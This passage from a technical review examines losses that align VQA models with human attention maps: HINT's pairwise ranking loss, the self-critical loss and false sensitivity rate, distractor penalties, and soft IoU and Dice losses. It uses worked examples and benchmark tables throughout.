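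4. For each selected pair, it adds the absolute difference between the two sensitivities to the loss.

If M is the set of misranked pairs, the alignment loss is

L_HINT = Σ_{(i,j) in M} |S_i − S_j|

Selvaraju and colleagues compare rankings because human scores lie between 0 and 1, while sensitivities have no fixed range. They compute sensitivities for the correct answer even when the model prefers a different one, since no one has marked the evidence for wrong answers and such evidence is hard to define. Because each S_i is already a gradient, minimising the loss requires second-order gradients.

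We can calculate the loss by hand if we treat the weights of the three example maps as sensitivities. Map A has no misranked pairs, so its loss is 0. Map B has three: the hand is below the plate by 0.05, the hand is below the window by 0.10, and the plate is below the window by 0.05. These differences add up to a loss of 0.20. In map C, all six pairs are misranked, and the loss is 1.0.

Each misranked pair contributes a gradient of the same size, which pushes the overrated region down and the underrated region up. The net push on a region equals the number of places by which it is out of order. In map B, the window is two places too high and the hand two places too low, so the window gets a downward push of 2 and the hand an upward push of 2. The plate is wrongly ranked above the hand and below the window, so its two pushes cancel. Unlike a steep sigmoid, the loss therefore gives the strongest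 correction to the regions furthest out of place.

### Closer to Kendall than to Spearman

HINT's loss resembles a different rank correlation, Kendall's, which depends only on how many pairs two rankings order differently. Piek and Petrov (2024), in *On a weighted generalization of Kendall's tau distance*, define Kendall's distance as the share of such pairs, and the coefficient as τ = 1 − 2 × distance. Map B misorders three of its six pairs, so its distance is 0.5 and its Kendall coefficient is 0, while its Spearman coefficient is 0.2. The two coefficients can differ more in longer lists. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau*, give bounds that allow Spearman's coefficient to be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5 when Kendall's is 0.

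Piek and Petrov also study a weighted distance, in which some misordered pairs count more than others. HINT's loss has this form, apart from the division by the total weight. In HINT's loss, a pair's weight is the difference between the model's two sensitivities.

Spearman's coefficient can be written as a sum over misordered pairs too. Schreyer, Paulin and Trutschnig (2015), in *On the exact region determined by Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho*, prove a continuous version of this result. For a list of regions, Σ d² is twice the sum, over the misordered pairs, of how many places apart the two regions are in the reference. All three measures thus add up the same pairs, but they weight them differently:

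| Misordered pair in map B | Kendall | Spearman | HINT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand below plate | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Hand below window | 1 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Plate below window | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Total | 3 | 4 | 0.20 |

HINT's loss is closer to Kendall's coefficient than to Spearman's because it uses only the order of each pair of regions in the human ranking, not how far apart they are. The match is not exact, because Kendall's coefficient also ignores the size of the model's differences, while HINT's loss does not. The gradient is also linked to Spearman's coefficient, because the number of places by which a region is out of order is the d_i in Spearman's formula.

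Using only the direction is a drawback when the reference is noisy. If one box has a human score of 0.51 and an overlapping box has 0.50, HINT gives their order the same weight as that of two boxes scoring 0.95 and 0.05. Detected boxes often overlap heavily, so many pairs are probably close to ties. A variant could skip these pairs or give them less weight, but it would again rely on the exact values of the human map.

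The weights also change during training, unlike those of Piek and Petrov. Training can reduce HINT's loss by putting a pair in the right order or by bringing the two sensitivities closer together while the order stays wrong.

### What a zero loss allows

Once every pair is in the right order, HINT's loss is zero and has no further effect, even if the banana is barely ahead of the other regions. Map A and the reference both have zero loss, and so would a map with the weights 0.253, 0.251, 0.249 and 0.247. KL divergence and squared error would continue to push such a map towards the reference. HINT's tolerance is useful if the human values are unreliable, but it doesn't ensure that the relevant region dominates the answer.

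The loss is also zero when all regions have equal scores, because every difference is zero. When the scores are sensitivities, a model that ignores the image therefore has zero loss, since its answer scores don't depend on any region. Halving all the sensitivities also halves the loss without correcting the order. Only the answer loss discourages this, and its effect may be weak on questions that a model can answer from their wording. The soft-rank loss doesn't have this flaw. With k = 10, four equal scores have a loss of 5.0, which is worse than map B's 3.7.

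A common way to prevent such solutions is to add a margin, which penalises a pair until the more important region is ahead by a set amount. Equal scores would then incur a penalty for every pair. But sensitivities have no fixed scale, so a margin that suits one question might be far too large or too small for another. HINT's formula does not include a margin.

The loss also covers only the correct answer. A model can rank the regions perfectly for "banana" and still give "hot dog" a higher score that is even more sensitive to the banana region. HINT relies on the answer loss to correct this.

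### Results on VQA-CP and VQA v2

Selvaraju and colleagues used 40,554 human maps, covering about 6% of the VQA data. For comparison, they also applied the same ranking loss to UpDn's attention weights instead of its sensitivities. The table shows percentage accuracy and breaks down the VQA-CP results by answer type.

| Model | VQA-CP, all | Yes/no | Number | Other | VQA v2, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
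| UpDn | 39.49 | 45.21 | 11.96 | 42.98 | 62.85 |
| Ranking loss on attention weights | 39.37 | 43.02 | 11.89 | 45.00 | 63.24 |
| HINT | 46.73 | 67.27 | 10.61 | 45.88 | 63.38 |

HINT raised accuracy on VQA-CP by 7.24 points and slightly raised accuracy on VQA v2. The gain on VQA v2 was unusual, because earlier methods for reducing reliance on the question had tended to lose accuracy on ordinary data. With human attention maps for only 1.5% of the dataset, HINT still improved accuracy on VQA-CP by about 5 points.

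Most of the improvement came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose by 22 points. Accuracy rose by 2.9 points on questions with other answers and fell by 1.4 on number questions. This pattern calls for caution because a model can do much better on yes/no questions in VQA-CP simply by relying less on which answer was common in training. An earlier method trained UpDn against a model that answered from the question alone. Without using human maps, it reached 65.49% on yes/no questions, almost as high as HINT. But its accuracy on "other" questions fell to 35.48%, clearly below HINT's.

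The accuracy figures therefore cannot show that HINT worked by improving visual grounding. *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) later reported similar gains with random references.

Selvaraju and colleagues also measured grounding more directly, using Spearman's rank correlation between the sensitivities for the correct answer and the human scores. They used this coefficient only for evaluation. It rose from −0.09 for the original UpDn to 0.18 with HINT. The change of sign shows that HINT altered the order of the regions rather than only shrinking the sensitivities, but 0.18 is a weak correlation for a model trained to match that order.

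These correlations are for the model trained on VQA v2, whose accuracy rose by only 0.53 points. Selvaraju and colleagues do not report them for the model trained on VQA-CP, where the large gain occurred. They say the test images come from VQA-CP's test split. VQA-CP rearranges the questions of VQA v2, so the model may have seen some of these examples in training, and the improvement on new images could be smaller.

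HINT's 0.18 also cannot be compared directly with the human agreement of 0.623, because Das and colleagues computed that figure on grid cells, while HINT's is for detected boxes. HINT also keeps the sign of each sensitivity, so a region that counts strongly against the answer ranks last. *Towards Transparent AI Systems* (2016) took absolute values instead, which would put such a region near the top. Under the VQA-HAT protocol, it found weak positive correlations with human maps for both a gradient method and one that covers parts of the image.

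Experiments on image captioning show that rank correlation and task performance can be only loosely connected. Selvaraju and colleagues used object outlines as the reference for words that name visible objects. On a split designed to penalize reliance on familiar combinations of objects, HINT raised the rank correlation from 0.008 to 0.17, but CIDEr, a measure of similarity to human captions, rose only from 0.90 to 0.92. On the standard split, CIDEr fell from 1.06 to 1.04.

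### Attention weights or gradients

The ranking loss on attention weights left VQA-CP accuracy almost unchanged, at 39.37%. Selvaraju and colleagues found this surprising because the base model, the human maps and the form of the loss were the same as in HINT. The comparison rules out some simple explanations of HINT's gain, such as additional fine-tuning on the questions with human maps, which should have improved the attention version too.

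They give two reasons for the difference. First, unlike a loss on attention weights, HINT's loss directly trains the layers after pooling. Second, they think gradients reflect what the model depends on more faithfully than attention weights do.

They tested the second claim by masking the features of one region at a time and taking the change in the score of the model's predicted answer as that region's importance. This occlusion importance had a rank correlation of 0.10 with attention and 0.48 with gradients. So UpDn's attention weights were a poor guide to which regions affected its answer, and its gradients were considerably better. This supports supervising sensitivities if the aim is to change what the answer depends on.

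The test gives weaker evidence about why HINT did better. Gradients and occlusion are related by design. Gradients measure how an answer's score responds to a tiny change in a region's features, and occlusion measures how it responds when those features are removed. Attention weights, by contrast, are the same for every candidate answer and are never negative. If a region receives a lot of attention and counts against the predicted answer, its attention weight correctly marks it as influential, but a signed occlusion score would rank it near the bottom. This may explain some of the difference between 0.10 and 0.48.

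The test also used the predicted answer, whereas HINT trains the sensitivities of the correct one. UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP is below 40%, so the two answers often differ. A correlation of 0.48 is also low enough that a model could have the right gradients and still depend on other regions.

Even if the link between attention and the answer is weak in one model, attention supervision might strengthen it. The answer loss continues to train the later layers, which could learn to rely more on the pooled features once attention selects better regions. Selvaraju and colleagues could have tested this by measuring occlusion importance again after the attention training, but they report no such measurement. The influence can also run the other way, since HINT moved UpDn's attention closer to human annotations without directly supervising the attention weights.

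The attention version may also have suffered from the choice of loss. Equal attention to all 36 regions has zero ranking loss, so training could reduce the loss by flattening the attention map instead of correcting it. KL from the reference does not permit this, and attention supervision with KL raised UpDn's accuracy on GQA in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Also, attention weights must sum to one but sensitivities need not, so the same multiplier on the answer loss can make the alignment loss much stronger in one case than in the other. The result is therefore good evidence against using this particular loss on attention weights, but weaker evidence against supervising attention in general.

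The breakdown by answer type is also hard to reconcile with the explanation based on faithfulness. On "other" questions, the attention version gained 2.0 points over UpDn and HINT gained 2.9. On yes/no questions, the two were 24 points apart. If HINT did better because gradients are a better guide to what the model depends on, its advantage should presumably have been substantial for both kinds of question.

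## False sensitivity rate and the self-critical loss

Wu and Mooney designed their method for wrong answers that depend on the right region, a case that HINT leaves to the answer loss. In the photograph of the man with a banana, UpDn's scores for "banana" and "hot dog" both depended on the banana, but "hot dog" scored higher. A rank correlation computed from the sensitivities for "banana" would not reveal this error.

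Wu and Mooney call this false sensitivity and report that it is common. In another of their examples, bathrooms are rare in the training questions of VQA-CP and bedrooms are the most common type of room, so models often call a bathroom a bedroom. A person would recognise a bathroom by its sink, so the sink should not raise the score for "bedroom".

### What the rate counts

The false sensitivity rate (FSR) compares two answers on a single region, called the key region. Among the regions that an explanation marks as relevant, the key region k is the one to which the correct answer is most sensitive. A question counts towards the rate if it meets two conditions:

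- The model's answer has a score of zero, which means that none of the ten people gave it.
- The model's answer is more sensitive to the key region than the correct answer is, so S(predicted, k) > S(correct, k).

FSR is the number of such questions divided by the number of all questions, including those the model answers correctly.

FSR is a count, so like a rank correlation it has no useful gradient. Wu and Mooney used it only for evaluation. For training, they used two other terms, an influence-strengthening loss and a self-critical loss, both computed from the same sensitivities.

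### Strengthening one relevant region

The influence-strengthening loss needs a set of proposed regions but not a ranking of them. This set can be the six objects that Wu and Mooney extract from each VQA-X explanation, or the six boxes that score highest on HINT's formula for VQA-HAT. The set may contain irrelevant objects, as long as it includes at least one that a person would use.

For a region i in the proposed set I and a region j outside it, the violation is the amount by which the correct answer is more sensitive to j:

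V(i, j) = max(S(correct, j) − S(correct, i), 0)

The loss adds up the violations for each proposed region and keeps the smallest total:

L_infl = min_{i in I} Σ_{j not in I} V(i, j)

The key region is the one with the smallest total violation. A higher sensitivity can only reduce a region's violations, so this is always the most sensitive region in the set. If several regions tie at zero, the verbal definition settles the choice. The loss is zero once the key region is at least as influential as every region outside the set. The order of the other proposed regions doesn't affect the loss, which suits written explanations because they name objects without ranking them.

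This tolerance can lead the loss to strengthen the wrong region, because the model's sensitivities determine which proposed region it strengthens. For the question "What utensil is pictured?", the explanation "There is a fork near the cake" puts both objects in the set of proposed regions. If the model's answer "fork" depends mostly on the cake, the loss will strengthen the cake. Like HINT's loss, the loss is zero when all sensitivities are equal.

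### Criticising the wrong answers

The self-critical loss starts from the key region and looks at the competition. Let B be the set of wrong answers that the model scores above the correct one, up to a maximum of five. The loss is

L_crit = Σ_{a in B} w(a) · [S(a, k) − S(correct, k)]

Wu and Mooney chose five because the pretrained model's top five answers scored 80.4% on VQA-CP, and a longer list raised this only marginally. The weight w(a) is the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between the word vectors of the two answers. If the correct answer is "cattle", the answer "cow" has a small weight because it is nearly right. For an answer of several words, Wu and Mooney sum the word vectors.

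In the four-region example, suppose the correct answer "banana" has sensitivities of 0.50 to the banana, 0.20 to the hand, 0.30 to the plate and 0.10 to the window. The proposed set contains the banana and the hand. The key region is the banana, and the strengthening loss is zero because the sensitivities to the plate and the window are both below 0.50. HINT's pairwise ranking loss would be 0.10, because the hand should rank above the plate but its sensitivity is 0.10 lower. Suppose also that "hot dog" is the only answer that outscores "banana", and that its word weight is 0.5.

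| Sensitivity of "hot dog" to the banana | Strengthening loss | Self-critical loss | Counted in FSR? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.5 × (0.70 − 0.50) = 0.10 | Yes |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.5 × (0.30 − 0.50) = −0.10 | No |

In the second row, the false sensitivity is gone, but the loss can still fall because it has no floor at zero. Its gradient with respect to the two sensitivities is as large as in the first row, so training can keep lowering the loss by making "hot dog" less sensitive to the banana or "banana" more sensitive to it. This ends only when "hot dog" no longer ranks above "banana" and drops out of B.

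At that moment the loss jumps from −0.10 to 0, so it is worse once the model answers correctly. This does little harm in training, because gradient descent doesn't respond to the jump and the ordinary answer loss favours the correct answer. But it makes a falling self-critical loss a poor sign of progress. Replacing each difference by max(difference, 0) would remove the gradient once the difference reaches zero and bring the loss closer to what FSR measures.

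*Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (Xiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies vision-language models that reason through latent tokens, internal vectors generated between the question and the answer in place of written reasoning. For each latent token, the method takes the attention the token receives from the correct answer and subtracts the average attention it receives from the model's own wrong answers, with a floor of zero. The difference helps determine how strongly training pulls the token towards the relevant visual features. It acts as a fixed weight, with no gradient passing through it, so training can't reduce the loss by changing the difference.

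With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this method averaged 63.7% over five benchmarks, compared with 60.4% for an earlier latent-reasoning method trained with reinforcement learning. The gain can't be credited to the contrast between answers alone, because Xiao and colleagues also added visual supervision, which the contrast guides.

### Should a wrong answer depend less on the evidence?

The self-critical loss assumes that a wrong answer should be less sensitive to the key region than the correct one. This is reasonable for answers such as "hot dog" and "banana", but less so for questions about an object's attributes. One peer reviewer of Wu and Mooney's paper gave the example "What color is the person's shirt?" (NeurIPS, 2019). A model has to use the shirt to judge every colour, including the wrong ones. The reviewer was later satisfied with Wu and Mooney's reply.

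Sensitivities have a sign, which partly answers this objection. The shirt can count for "white" and against "blue", so both answers can depend on it while the loss stays low. However, the measure sums the gradient over all 2,048 features, and raising every feature of a blue shirt at once doesn't make it bluer or whiter. The sign of the sum is therefore only a rough guide to which colour the shirt supports.

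The word weights may also reduce the problem. Word vectors tend to place words from similar contexts close together, so the pair "white" and "blue" probably has a low weight even though only one can be right. That would protect attribute questions from a doubtful penalty, but it would also weaken the loss when a model does confuse two colours. Another NeurIPS reviewer asked for an experiment without the weights, but the paper's ablations don't include one.

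Yes/no questions raise the same difficulty. The evidence for answering "Is the man eating a banana?" is the banana, whether the answer is yes or no. If the loss worked by separating the evidence for competing answers, its largest gains would be unlikely to come on yes/no questions.

The self-critical loss could help in a simpler way, by acting partly as a penalty on popular wrong answers, whichever region it used. UpDn's answer scores come from a sigmoid, whose slope at a score of p is p(1 − p). Sensitivity contains this slope as a factor, so an answer becomes less sensitive to every region as its score approaches zero. When a wrong answer scores below 0.5 and the key region supports it, training can therefore reduce the loss just by making that answer less likely.

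### Accuracy on VQA-CP

Wu and Mooney first trained UpDn in the ordinary way, then fine-tuned it with the strengthening loss on questions that have explanations, and finally fine-tuned it again with both losses. The table gives percentage accuracy, and the self-critical results are averages over three runs.

| Training | Source of regions | VQA-CP, all | Yes/no | Number | Other | VQA v2, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
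| UpDn | None | 39.7 | 42.7 | 11.9 | 46.1 | 63.5 |
| HINT | VQA-HAT | 47.7 | 70.0 | 10.7 | 46.3 | 62.5 |
| Both losses | Question and answer | 48.47 | 70.41 | 10.42 | 47.29 | 62.3 |
| Both losses | VQA-HAT | 49.17 | 71.55 | 10.72 | 47.49 | 62.2 |
| Both losses | VQA-X | 49.45 | 72.36 | 10.93 | 48.02 | 62.2 |

With the same human maps, the two losses beat HINT by about 1.5 points. A weak baseline does not explain the advantage, because the HINT figure here is a point higher than the 46.73% that Selvaraju and colleagues reported. VQA-X did slightly better than VQA-HAT with about half as many explanations, but a NeurIPS reviewer reasonably considered the 0.3-point difference insignificant.

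Human explanations added little accuracy over regions chosen from the nouns in the question and answer, which gave 48.47%, only a point less than VQA-X. These automatic sets contained 57.1% of the objects in the VQA-X sets and 54.3% of those in the VQA-HAT sets. Either the shared objects are the ones that matter, or the method does not depend much on which objects it receives. Later experiments favour the second possibility, because random references reached similar accuracy.

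As with HINT, most of the improvement came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose by almost 30 points with VQA-X. It rose by 1.9 points on "other" questions and fell by a point on number questions. Wu and Mooney attribute the poor counting results to the fact that counting requires considering all the relevant objects together, while their loss penalises sensitivity for only one object. A NeurIPS reviewer objected more broadly that the method assumes one prominent object is enough to answer a question.

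In Wu and Mooney's table, accuracy on VQA v2 fell by 1.3 points, which suggests that criticising wrong answers slightly reduces accuracy. They nevertheless call the result competitive with earlier methods and conclude that the criticism at least doesn't hurt.

### How much each loss contributed

The ablations, all run on VQA-X, separate the two loss terms. Each term's weight is its multiplier in the training objective.

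| Strengthening weight | Self-critical weight | VQA-CP, all | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 39.7 | 42.7 | 11.9 | 46.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 46.6 | 62.2 | 12.1 | 47.9 |
| 20 | 0 | 47.8 | 67.9 | 12.4 | 47.0 |
| 80 | 0 | 47.0 | 64.3 | 11.8 | 47.5 |
| 20 | 500 | 48.7 | 70.0 | 10.4 | 47.8 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 49.5 | 72.2 | 11.0 | 48.1 |
| 20 | 6,000 | 49.0 | 71.6 | 10.9 | 47.8 |

The strengthening loss alone produced 8.1 of the 9.8 points gained. Adding the self-critical loss, which gave the paper its name, produced the other 1.7, less than a fifth of the improvement. The table has no run with only the self-critical loss, but one NeurIPS reviewer appears to credit it with 6.3 points on its own. If that figure is right, the effects of the two losses largely overlap.

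Moving from a strengthening weight of just 5 to the best combination of both losses raised accuracy on yes/no questions by 10 points, but accuracy on "other" questions by only 0.2 points, from 47.9%. Nearly all the benefit of stronger alignment losses thus came from questions on which a model can improve by changing how often it answers "yes". Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) point out in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* that "no" is more common than "yes" in VQA-CP's training set but less common in its test set.

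Accuracy is not very sensitive to the settings. It changes by less than a point when the self-critical weight varies twelvefold. With VQA-HAT, as the number of proposed regions varied from four to ten, accuracy ranged from 48.3% with ten regions to 49.2% with six. But these comparisons use the test questions. VQA-CP has no validation set, as Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) note in *Greedy Gradient Ensemble for Robust Visual Question Answering*, so the best settings may partly fit the test set.

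Wu and Mooney also tested the method on artificial data in which they knew the relevant input. Each example was a point in the plane from one of two clusters, which differed only in horizontal position. They made one cluster rare in training and common in the test, and marked the horizontal coordinate as important.

| Share of the rare cluster in training | Baseline accuracy | With both losses |
|---|---|---|
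| 5% | 77.4% | 79.8% |
| 10% | 80.3% | 86.2% |
| 20% | 88.5% | 89.6% |
| 50% (no change between training and test) | 95.1% | 95.0% |

The losses helped when the frequencies changed and made no real difference otherwise. This result fits the aim of the method, but it would also fit a general correction for unequal frequencies. A run with the irrelevant vertical coordinate marked as important could have distinguished between these explanations, but the paper doesn't report one.

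### Reading the fall in FSR

FSR fell sharply after training with both losses. Part of the drop comes from how the rate is calculated. Its denominator is all questions, so when a model answers more of them correctly, fewer wrong answers can count toward FSR, and the rate falls even if the remaining errors are of the same kind.

Dividing FSR by the share of wrong answers gives the rate among errors. Wu and Mooney do not report that share, but 100% minus accuracy is a reasonable estimate. The last column below uses it to approximate the rate among errors.

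| Training | FSR, all questions | Accuracy | Approximate rate among wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 35.5% | 39.7% | 59% |
| Both losses, question and answer | 22.6% | 48.47% | 44% |
| Both losses, VQA-HAT | 20.4% | 49.17% | 40% |
| Both losses, VQA-X | 19.6% | 49.45% | 39% |

The approximation is needed because VQA accuracy includes partial credit. An answer that only one or two people gave lowers accuracy but does not count as an error in FSR. There are therefore fewer zero-score answers than the calculation assumes, so the true rates among them are somewhat higher than the table shows.

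Errors did become less likely to involve false sensitivity, though the change is smaller than the reported figures suggest. If the share of UpDn's errors involving false sensitivity had stayed at 59%, the higher accuracy with VQA-HAT alone would have reduced FSR from 35.5% to about 30%, which accounts for more than a third of the reported fall.

A fall in the false sensitivity rate (FSR) is weak evidence of better grounding, because the self-critical loss directly trains the difference in sensitivity whose sign FSR records. The fall shows that training changed this difference as intended and that the change carried over to test questions. It doesn't show which loss was responsible, since the strengthening loss can also lower FSR by raising the correct answer's sensitivity to the key region. Wu and Mooney report no FSR for HINT or for the strengthening loss alone.

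The measure has other weaknesses:

- A model that ignores the image has an FSR of zero, because all its sensitivities are zero and no answer exceeds another.
- A tiny difference in sensitivity counts as much as a large one.
- The key region depends on the model's own sensitivities, so it can change with training. The rates before and after may refer to different regions for the same question.
- VQA-HAT covers about 9% of VQA-CP and VQA-X about 5%. Wu and Mooney give FSR for all test questions without explaining how they chose the proposed regions for the rest.

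The slope of the sigmoid also affects the count. Suppose a wrong answer scores 0.40 and the correct one 0.10, and that raising the banana's features would increase both raw scores equally. The sigmoid's slopes at these scores are 0.24 and 0.09, so the wrong answer's score is more than twice as sensitive to the banana, and the question counts as false sensitivity even though the effect on the raw scores is the same. Since a wrong prediction always outscores the correct answer, this could inflate FSR whenever scores are low. Comparing gradients of the raw scores would avoid the problem.

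### Other measures of the same failure

Han and colleagues later proposed "correct grounding but wrong prediction" (CGW), the share of wrong answers for which the model still located the relevant region, judged by its attention weights. They usually consider about four of the most attended regions. On VQA-CP, CGW is 40.63% for UpDn and 34.87% for HINT. A version of HINT trained on inverted human scores, which rank irrelevant regions highest, has a CGW of 39.11%, close to UpDn. So by this measure, HINT's improvement did depend on correct human maps.

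However, a model can have a low CGW simply because its attention rarely falls on the relevant region. For example, BAN, another VQA model, has a CGW of only 5.19%, but the corresponding rate among its correct answers is only 5.33%. Han and colleagues therefore subtract CGW from the rate among correct answers. The difference is 0.14 points for BAN, 3.91 for UpDn and 10.34 for HINT. A similar subtraction would help with FSR's failure to detect models that ignore the image. But CGW cannot replace FSR, because all candidate answers share one set of attention weights, and a measure based on those weights can't identify what "hot dog" depends on and "banana" does not.

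The results for correct answers are less encouraging. Shrestha and colleagues repeated the self-critical training with VQA-X, using loss weights of 3 and 1,000 because these worked better for them than the published values. For 80.22% of the questions the model answered correctly, the most sensitive region was not among the three most relevant. Any of six regions can satisfy the strengthening loss, so a model can meet that criterion and still fail this stricter test. Even so, such a high rate suggests that what the model learned about relevant regions carried over poorly to new questions.

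Rank correlation barely changed either. Shrestha and colleagues measured a Spearman coefficient between the sensitivities and the reference scores of 0.034 after self-critical training, against 0.011 for UpDn. Neither loss trains the model to match a full ranking, so a low coefficient alone would not count against them. Together with the 80.22%, the low coefficient makes better grounding an unlikely explanation for the accuracy gain of nearly ten points.

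### Penalising attention to distractors

Like the self-critical loss, Chen and colleagues' AiR-C method learns from likely mistakes. It supplements ordinary attention supervision with a penalty for attending to distracting regions, whereas the self-critical loss penalises wrong answers for using the right region. If other questions about the photograph often mention the window, AiR-C might treat the window as a distractor and reduce its attention weight. This would not correct a model that attends to the banana and answers "hot dog".

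The self-critical loss switches off when the model ranks the correct answer first, but AiR-C's penalty applies whatever the model answers. With a single distractor of attention weight α, the size of the penalty's gradient with respect to the region's raw score is proportional to 1 − α, so it grows as the weight shrinks. A mislabelled distractor could therefore do lasting harm. To reduce this risk, Chen and colleagues limit a distractor's overlap with any relevant region to 30% of the smaller box.

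Chen and colleagues base their case for distractors on a comparison between models. The attention maps of UpDn and MUTAN had a rank correlation of 0.610 on questions that both answered correctly and 0.698 on questions that both got wrong. The correlation was also higher on questions that both models got wrong for the other five pairs. They infer that the same salient objects mislead different models. That is plausible, but the models also share an object detector, and they could fail together because it missed or misidentified the relevant object.

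The penalty improved accuracy by less than a point on GQA and also on IQVA, a set of questions about 360-degree videos. Accuracy on IQVA was 39.73% without attention supervision, 40.55% with supervision towards relevant regions, and 41.10% with both that supervision and the penalty. These gains are not comparable with the ten-point gain on VQA-CP, where the answer frequencies change between training and test.

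The effect on attention was clearer. The average standardised attention inside the relevant boxes rose from 1.74 to 2.02, so the penalty moved attention towards the evidence even though it only specified where not to attend. To test how much accuracy could gain from better attention, Chen and colleagues replaced the attention weights of a trained UpDn with the reference weights, which raised accuracy by 8.00 points. Using random weights instead lowered it by 7.39 points. UpDn's answers on GQA therefore depend on where it attends, and AiR-C achieved only a small part of the possible gain.

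## Intersection over union as a loss and as a score

Intersection over union (IoU) combines in one number how much of the marked area a model's attention covers and how far the attention extends outside it. Neither is measured by the false sensitivity rate, which depends on a single region, or by rank correlation, which depends on the order of all regions. VQA researchers have mostly used IoU as a score, but some recent models train on the IoU of boxes they give in their answers.

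### Regions with hard edges

Let P be the set of regions a model relies on and R the set that people marked. Then

IoU = |P ∩ R| / |P ∪ R|

where the bars stand for area, or for the number of regions if they are all the same size. IoU is 1 when the two sets are identical and 0 when they share nothing. It is a strict measure: two boxes of 100 pixels that share 50 have an IoU of 50/150, or one third, although half of each box is correct.

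Attention weights do not form a set, so computing IoU requires a rule for which regions count. One rule takes the regions with the highest weights, and another takes all regions above a fixed weight. In the banana example, applying the same rule to the reference and to each map gives these values:

| IoU | Top region | Top two | Top three | Weight of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
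| Map B | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Map C | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

When the top two regions are selected, map A scores 1 and map B, which selects the banana and the window, scores a third. With a cut-off of 0.5, B scores 1 and A scores 0, because none of A's weights is that high. When the top three are selected, B does no better than C, which ranks the regions in reverse order. An IoU for attention therefore means little unless the rule for selecting regions is known.

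The cut-off also removes the gradient. Moving 0.01 of map A's weight from the hand to the plate leaves the top two regions unchanged, so the IoU stays at 1. Moving slightly more than 0.02 makes the plate overtake the hand, and the IoU drops to 1/3. As with ranks, the derivative is zero or undefined everywhere, so gradient descent cannot minimise a loss of one minus this IoU.

### Soft IoU

Soft IoU avoids the cut-off by replacing the intersection with a sum of minima and the union with a sum of maxima:

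soft IoU = Σ_i min(α_i, p_i) / Σ_i max(α_i, p_i)

Soft IoU equals ordinary IoU when every value is 0 or 1. The corresponding loss is 1 − soft IoU. For map A, the minima add up to 0.67 and the maxima to 1.33, so soft IoU is about 0.50. It is 0.60 for map B and 0.25 for map C. Soft IoU ranks B above A, the reverse of the result for the top two regions. A's score is also not far above the 0.43 that uniform attention would get.

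When both maps sum to one, soft IoU is a disguised form of a simpler quantity, the total variation distance (TV), which is half the sum of the absolute differences |α_i − p_i|. For any region, the minimum and the maximum add up to α_i + p_i, and they differ by |α_i − p_i|. Summing over the regions, the intersection and the union add up to 2 and differ by 2 TV. The intersection is therefore 1 − TV and the union 1 + TV, so

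soft IoU = (1 − TV) / (1 + TV)

Map B has a total variation (TV) distance of 0.25, so its soft IoU is 0.75/1.25 = 0.60. Because soft IoU always falls as TV rises, the two measures rank any set of maps for the same question in the same order. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* uses the numerator of soft IoU as a score in its extra checks, under the name histogram intersection.

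Soft IoU therefore matches the reference value by value, as squared error and KL divergence do. It is less sensitive than squared error to single large errors, because one region off by 0.3 changes TV only as much as three regions each off by 0.1. But like squared error, it gives a small gradient for neglected regions. For the hand in map B, the gradient of 1 − soft IoU with respect to the raw score has size 0.06, about a quarter of the gradient under KL.

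The Dice coefficient divides twice the intersection by the sum of the two areas. It equals 2 IoU / (1 + IoU), so it ranks maps against a given reference in the same order as IoU. Its soft version can use either the minima above or the products α_i p_i. The two forms agree when the reference contains only zeros and ones, but not when it is graded. For two maps that each sum to one, the product form reduces to Σ_i α_i p_i. In the banana example, this is 0.46 for a model that matches the reference exactly and 0.60 for one that puts all its attention on the banana. A loss built on the product form would therefore train the model away from a graded reference.

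*Attention IoU* (2025) proposes a further generalisation for studying bias in image classifiers. It rescales the maps within the formula, so multiplying either one by a constant does not change the score. By contrast, halving one of two identical maps lowers their soft IoU from 1 to 0.5.

### When the reference is a mask

Scale matters most when the reference is a binary mask, with 1 for each relevant region and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the mask marks r regions and the model places a share g of its attention inside them. Attention weights never exceed 1, so inside the mask the minimum is the attention weight and the maximum is 1. Outside it, the minimum is 0 and the maximum is the attention weight. The minima add up to g and the maxima to r + (1 − g), which gives

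soft IoU = g / (r + 1 − g)

Even a model with all its attention inside the mask scores only 1/r. The score also doesn't depend on how attention is spread within the mask. If the mask covers a banana and a hand, a model could shift all its attention from the hand to the banana without lowering its score.

Both effects disappear if the mask is first divided by r so that it sums to one. Soft IoU can then reach 1, but only if the attention is spread evenly over the marked regions. This choice alone can change which map is better:

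| Soft IoU | Graded reference | Mask of ones | Mask rescaled to sum to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Map B | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Map C | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Highest possible | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |

Against the mask of ones, B does better because 75% of its attention is inside the mask, compared with 57% of A's. Against the rescaled mask, A does slightly better because its attention is divided more evenly between the banana and the hand.

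The upper limit of 1/r also makes 1 − soft IoU a poor training loss for large masks. If the evidence covers 100 patches, the loss can vary only between 0.99 and 1. A question about a large object would have far less influence on training than one about a small object.

### Training with a Dice loss

Taking the logarithm removes this dependence on size. Mahajan, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Guided Alignment in Efficient Vision-Language Models*, trained attention weights with the negative logarithm of a Dice coefficient. Their model, AGE-VLM, adds cross-attention layers to a language model with one billion parameters, so that the text can attend to image patches. An automatic procedure based on the Segment Anything Model (SAM) produces the reference masks by outlining whatever the text describes. In every cross-attention layer, the loss compares each mask with the attention averaged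 over heads and text tokens.

Mahajan and colleagues chose Dice because it directly optimises the overlap between the prediction and the mask. With attention that sums to one, though, their formula simplifies. The numerator is 2g and the denominator r + 1, so the loss is

−log g + log((r + 1)/2)

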